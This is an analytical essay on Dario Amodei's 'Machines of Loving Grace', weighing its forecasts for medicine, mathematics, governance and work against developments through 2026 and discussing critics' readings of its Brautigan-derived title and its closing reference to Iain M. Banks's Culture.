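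Amodei gives no figure for governance, and he sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour democracy or peace, since it can help both sides in a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He mostly offers a strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from its adversaries and build a military lead, while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that join. Success could bring an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead, but he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely". He also imagines AI that makes courts fairer and helps people claim the public services they are entitled to. He admits these ideas are vague and may be "unrealistically utopian".

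Amodei writes least about work and meaning, because he says he lacks clear answers. He is not very worried about meaning, since people already enjoy swimming or video games without being the best at them. Income worries him more. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, he expects the remaining 10% to become more valuable and keep people employed. Eventually, he predicts, AI will become so capable and cheap that this stops working, and "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He mentions a universal basic income and an economy in which AI systems hand out resources to people, but doesn't commit to either.

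### The forecasts in late 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held "for only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are the observed pattern that more computing power produces more capable models. *Machines of Loving Grace* had given 2026 only as the earliest plausible date, so its prediction has not failed. But by Amodei's own account, powerful AI had not arrived by June, so the five to ten years had not begun. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, that period will end between 2032 and 2038.

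AI already meets one part of Amodei's definition by proving famous open theorems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In December Anthropic posted a short paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Under Amodei's framework, one would expect mathematics to advance early, because a proof needs no cell cultures or patients and a computer can check it.

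Medicine is also advancing, but more slowly. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Claude has found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. If it proves useful, it will be the kind of discovery the essay's biology argument depends on. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last large round of testing before approval. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Cossed Wires*, rightly uses the company's work as an example of a nobler side to the AI hype. Even so, the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. If testing keeps setting the pace, that will support Amodei's account of the limits, but it will be little evidence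 of how quickly a far more capable AI would get around them.

His estimate of a one-year delay per drug looks harder to defend. In June Amodei himself said drugs usually take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. At that pace, a drug that entered the pipeline three years after powerful AI arrived would come out at about the end of his ten-year window. He also warned that without reform AI would "simply jam or overload" the system. He wants regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI predictions of toxicity, simulated control groups and early signs of benefit in place of some slower tests. His forecast depends on drugs that work extremely well, regulators who change their methods, or both.

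In a video for Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, Amodei gave investors a simpler version of the essay's predictions, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that timetable impossible, according to Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026). MIT Technology Review was also doubtful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing and no algorithm can skip that. It added that Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug company, had raised $5 billion but had yet to begin a human trial.

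These objections are strong against the video but weaker against the essay, where Amodei starts the countdown only once powerful AI exists and accepts that some rare cancers may survive and existing Alzheimer's damage may be permanent. His remarks later that month, quoted in Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026), were closer to the essay. He said that "all we have are early results" and that trials would still take time. Nobody can yet say whether the five-to-ten-year forecast is right. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* gives an average score of 18 out of 100, which the site describes as a judgement rather than a measurement.

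### The missing risks

Some readers objected less to the forecasts than to Amodei's choice of subject. In an online discussion of the essay, one critic argued that he had picked beliefs that made a favourable story about AI over those that would best help ordinary people understand it. The critic said that Amodei had written a long, accessible account of the benefits, while the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on his website or Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote of "catastrophic" risks, which the critic thought many readers would take to mean something much smaller. Because Anthropic sells AI, the critic expected this selection to mislead the public in the company's favour.

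Others replied that Amodei opens with the risks and says plainly that he is describing a world in which things go well. He had also already made his concern public by signing a statement on the risk of extinction from AI and raising existential risk in written testimony to the US Senate in 2023. But the critic's main complaint was about what the wider public would hear, and far more people were likely to read a hopeful essay than Senate testimony.

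In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei explains that he usually talks about AI's risks because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices can greatly change the risks. He also worries that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology. He still wrote about the benefits because he thinks people need hope as well as fear to motivate them. In his January 2026 essay on the risks, he added that he had wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for, which both enthusiasts for faster AI and safety advocates seemed to have failed to do.

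That later essay answers part of the objection, and so does the one from June, in which Amodei writes that AI acting on its own could in extreme cases "threaten humanity itself". In the June essay he also calls for compulsory testing of the most advanced models, with power to block a release, similar to the way aircraft are regulated. The charge that he avoids the subject in public was much stronger in October 2024 than it is now. The omission still matters for the original forecasts, because they all assume that people have kept AI under control. Amodei doesn't estimate how likely that is, so even a reader who accepts his whole argument about biology can't work out from the original essay how likely the cures are.

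## Does the borrowed title read as earnest?

Amodei never explains his title or discusses Brautigan's poem in the roughly 14,000-word essay. He uses the last four of the eight words in the poem's title and adds a footnote that only links to the poem on a poetry website. An interviewer asked him about it in February 2026, sixteen months after publication, but the essay's first readers had to judge the title from the link and the essay itself.

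Amodei dropped "All Watched Over by" from Brautigan's title, leaving the machines but not the people they watch over. The cut also removes the hint of surveillance, which Amodei counts among the main tools of autocrats. He may have cut the words for that reason, or because a short title is handier. John Markoff had already made the same cut for his 2015 book. Amodei does not seem to have been hiding the rest, since his footnote links to the poem, where readers can see the full title, the watching machines and the speaker's three exclamation marks.

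### Signs that he means it

The subtitle, "How AI Could Transform the World for the Better", suggests that the title is earnest. Amodei also says he means his predictions "earnestly and sincerely". He is describing the predictions rather than the title, but a mocking title would undermine them by inviting readers to doubt the predicted cures before reading about them.

The ending is the most emotional part of the essay, and it seems free of irony. Amodei imagines people seeing disease and poverty recede within a decade, and suspects that many will weep. He thinks they would be moved less by their own gain than by seeing long-held ideals come true all at once. In the last paragraph he calls this future "a thing of transcendent beauty".

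Some early readers saw no conflict between the title and the essay. Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped*, from October 2024, describes the poem as one that "pines for a future harmony" between people and the benevolent computers that have set them free, a reading that makes the title a good match for the essay.

A sincere writer can still choose a slightly ironic title. Amodei expects many people to see his vision as "an absurd fantasy", and he may have borrowed a phrase from a hippie daydream to admit this in advance, though nothing in the essay confirms this. Brautigan makes a similar admission in the poem with "I like to think".

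### Grace and science fiction

The title fits badly with the rule against grandiosity that Amodei sets for himself at the start. He dislikes it when AI leaders talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and he thinks it dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms", but "grace" is itself a religious term. Sherwood News observed more broadly that Amodei complains of other executives' grandiosity and then "goes pretty big himself".

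"Grace" also has a milder sense, and a reader could take the title to mean little more than "kindly machines". The machines in the essay offer little grace in the strict sense of unearned favour. The AI that helps people claim public services would get them what they are "legally entitled to", which they are already owed. In one version of Amodei's future economy, AI systems hand out resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", so people would have to earn those too. A universal basic income comes closer to grace, but Amodei suspects it would be only a small part of the solution.

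His other rule is to avoid the "baggage" of science fiction. He thinks its tone brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable and puts most people off, though he doesn't object that the technologies are impossible. A title from San Francisco in 1967 could have the same problem, since it comes with its own assumptions about work, nature and who should be in charge.

Amodei then openly breaks the rule by closing with *The Player of Games*, one of Iain M. Banks's novels set in a society called the Culture. In a footnote he admits the lapse and says in his defense that science fiction is one of the few sources of ambitious thought experiments about the future. He doesn't mention an earlier lapse, his suggestion that a future economy might run on "Whuffie points", the reputation currency in a Cory Doctorow novel. He offers no similar excuse for the religious language.

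The choice of Banks matters for the title because the Culture is a society that machines watch over. Vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run its spaceships and artificial worlds, and its people live in abundance without having to work. Amodei cut "All Watched Over by" from the poem's title, but he ends the essay with a picture of such a society.

In the novel, a game-player from the Culture visits a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a very complex game, and he beats the emperor at it. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy". He leaves out that the Culture's secret service, Special Circumstances, manoeuvred the player into the journey and used him to help bring the empire down. A story in which well-meaning machines secretly steer a man is an awkward illustration of loving grace, and it is much closer to what suspicious readers take "watched over"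 to mean.

Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, make Special Circumstances central to their account of why AI executives like Banks. They list Amodei with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis among his admirers, and cite the common complaint that technology billionaires mistake cautionary tales for plans. They themselves accept that the Culture is a utopia of sorts, but worry that the novels make government by superintelligent machines seem normal and leave little room for democratic politics.

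That is a fair worry about Amodei's ending, but they get his reasoning wrong. They say he thinks the Culture wins because it uses AI to short-circuit competition and violence. Amodei credits the pull of many small moral choices, such as agreeing that children should not die of preventable disease, and thinks AI would only get people to the same destination sooner. The complaint about misreading also concerns science fiction, not Brautigan.

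### The poem and the essay compared

Brautigan's speaker welcomes being "free of our labors" without reservation and never mentions who would pay for it. Amodei is least able to solve that problem. He expects people to keep an economic role for a while even if AI becomes better at everything, as long as it remains too expensive to use for some tasks. After that he foresees a change as large as the one from feudalism to industry, and warns that it could go in "exploitative or dystopian directions". He is closer to Brautigan on how people would fill their days. He thinks it is probably a mistake to fear that life without jobs would have no purpose, and suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought the same about a well-fed life without hunting.

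The poem's return to nature has almost no counterpart in the essay. Brautigan imagines people rejoining their "mammal brothers and sisters", but Amodei expects them to gain control over biology, including their own. He looks forward to screening embryos for disease, and suggests wiping out disease-carrying mosquitoes with gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Davis calls this outlook "a soft transhumanism", a mild form of the hope that technology will let people remake themselves. Amodei does hope lab-grown meat will reduce factory farming, which would benefit other mammals, but he lists the technology as a measure against climate change.

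Amodei sounds most like the Haight-Ashbury counterculture when he writes about the mind. He notes that many people have had extraordinary moments of revelation, love or meditative peace, sometimes with the help of drugs. He thinks AI-assisted neuroscience could make such moments a larger part of people's lives.

Amodei wants machines to keep watch, mainly over the authorities. He writes that AI tools could "monitor for violations of fundamental rights" by courts and police, and so make constitutions "more self-enforcing". This is cybernetics in the engineers' sense, in which a system detects departures from a set standard, here the constitution, and corrects them. But Amodei doesn't say who would act on the machines' warnings. He does want researchers to examine legal AI systems for hidden biases, so somebody would be checking the machines, whereas in the poem they watch over everyone and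 nobody checks them.

Amodei is less consistent about letting machines take charge. He says governments should not turn their economic policy over to an AI, even if it could plan a whole economy. Soon afterwards he imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" helping poor countries grow, and in the section on work he considers an economy that AI systems run themselves. His scenarios get closer to Brautigan's last line as he looks further ahead.

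The poem and the essay differ most in patience. The poem's speaker is in a hurry, as his asides show, while Amodei hedges. In a footnote, Amodei advises enthusiasts who will find his forecasts tame to "touch grass", internet slang for going outside, and says that society probably could not absorb much faster change without severe turbulence.

Amodei hedges less towards the end of the essay. He finds something "blindingly obvious" about his vision, as if many different attempts to imagine a good world must lead to roughly the same place. That sounds a lot like the poem's "it has to be!" A few paragraphs later he pulls back slightly, saying that humanity was heading there "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", a qualification that would not have worked in the poem.

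### What readers heard in the title

daHIFI (2024) posted the essay on the discussion site MetaFilter as *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right*, a heading that imitates the names of Banks's spaceships. The first reply quoted Donald Fagen's "I.G.Y." (1982), in which the singer looks forward to "a just machine to make big decisions", and another reader had planned to post the same lines. Fagen sings as an optimist of the late 1950s, and the song is ironic because listeners know that the future he expected never arrived. The two readers were evidently teasing Amodei for techno-utopianism, but they used Fagen's irony rather than Brautigan's. Other replies were blunter. One paraphrased the essay as a plea for investors' money, and another said Amodei assumed "fully automated luxury space communism" without explaining who would pay for the laboratories.

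In *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"*, the commentator Richard D. North (2025) says the title is either "lightly ironic" or a giveaway of Amodei's "deep dreaminess", and asks whether anyone seriously believes that computers will attain loving grace. By the end he leans towards dreaminess, calling Amodei "a self-declared liberal dreamer". But Amodei's forecasts depend on computers being extremely capable and acting on human values, which is a large assumption, and he doesn't predict that they will love anybody.

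North also says that looking into the poem soon leads to Ayn Rand and Alan Greenspan, and from there to the financial crash. Rand and Greenspan come from Curtis's documentary, which borrows the poem's title, and not from the poem itself. Some of the sourness North hears in Amodei's phrase probably comes from the documentary too. Someone who met the phrase through Curtis could reasonably find it an odd choice for a hopeful essay, whatever Brautigan meant by it.

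Davis points out that Amodei takes his title from a well-known poem "which he nonetheless does not discuss". Davis thinks the central question about the poem is how ironic it is, and that this question also bears on whether people can still imagine a good technological future. He finds "an engineer's cluelessness" in the essay alongside an engineer's care, but this describes how Amodei sets out the benefits of AI, not how Amodei reads poetry.

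Neither North's choice between irony and dreaminess nor Davis's question amounts to a claim that Amodei missed a joke. To support that claim, a critic would have to show that the poem is ironic, which is doubtful, and that Amodei didn't know some people read it that way. A footnote without comment isn't enough to establish that he didn't know, because a writer who knew the poem was ambiguous might leave it unexplained for that reason.

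Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) raises a stronger objection to the title, one that doesn't depend on irony. It argues that the full phrase now suggests a benevolent dictator, with humanity "cradled in the arms" of a powerful AI. The post connects this with Amodei's idea of AI systems that decide what to reward in humans, which makes them look like parents controlling their children's allowance. Its author works on AI safety and wrote the post after a conversation with Sam Altman, head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The author contrasts this vision with that of the 1970s hackers, who wanted computers to become small and cheap so that ordinary people could control them. AI has instead moved into ever larger datacenters, and the author asks who would rule Amodei's country of geniuses.

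Amodei can answer part of this. He doesn't commit to the AI-run economy, and says all the options have "tons of possible problems". He also imagines giving dissidents an AI adviser modelled on Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. Everyone would carry it in their pocket and no dictator could block it, an idea the founders of Community Memory might have liked. But the question about ownership remains, because somebody owns the datacenter. Windows on Theory is less convincing when it credits Brautigan with the hackers' decentralised vision, because the machines are looking after everyone by the last stanza, even if the meadow may be decentralised.

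Kate Aronoff makes a related complaint about Amodei's authority in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*, published in The New Republic in June 2026. She attacks his proposals for regulating AI and argues that he poses as a man with special knowledge but, like every chief executive, wants to write his own rules. Amodei would presumably reject the headline's description of him, since his 2024 essay called it dangerous to see companies as "unilaterally shaping the world". Still, putting "grace" in the essay's title risks encouraging the idea that he is building a god.

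### The title after the later essays

In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a sequel to the 2024 essay. In it, he describes the earlier essay as "the dream of a civilization that had made it through to adulthood", one that had dealt with the risks and applied powerful AI "with skill and compassion". The word "dream" brings him closer to Brautigan's "I like to think". The compassion seems to belong to the civilization using the machines. If the title worked the same way, the loving grace would lie in how people use AI, which would answer North's question about computers. This reading is attractive, but Amodei was summarising his essay fifteen months later, not explaining its title.

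The second title is also borrowed, from a scene in the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. This time Amodei explains the source in his first paragraph. He then calls the present "a rite of passage", but soon afterwards criticises people who discuss AI's risks in a quasi-religious way or in language that recalls science fiction. He did much the same in 2024. Amodei seems to distrust this kind of language in general but use it when he wants to move people, which makes the earlier title look more like a habit than a coded joke.

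In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown in AI. That essay doesn't show that he was joking when he borrowed the title two years earlier. His caution does sit awkwardly with Brautigan's speaker, who wants paradise "right now, please!" But Amodei had already defended a slower pace in 2024, and someone can long for that paradise while fearing how fast AI is developing.

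It has changed how at least one reader, Davis, hears him. When Davis returned to the 2024 essay in a piece written that month, he could no longer imagine the benefits it describes outweighing the harms now coming into view. He argues that an AI that made cancer research ten or a hundred times better would do the same for scams, surveillance and weapons. Davis now sees the appeal of the essay's paradise but can't believe in it, which is much how a reader who takes the poem as ironic responds to the poem.
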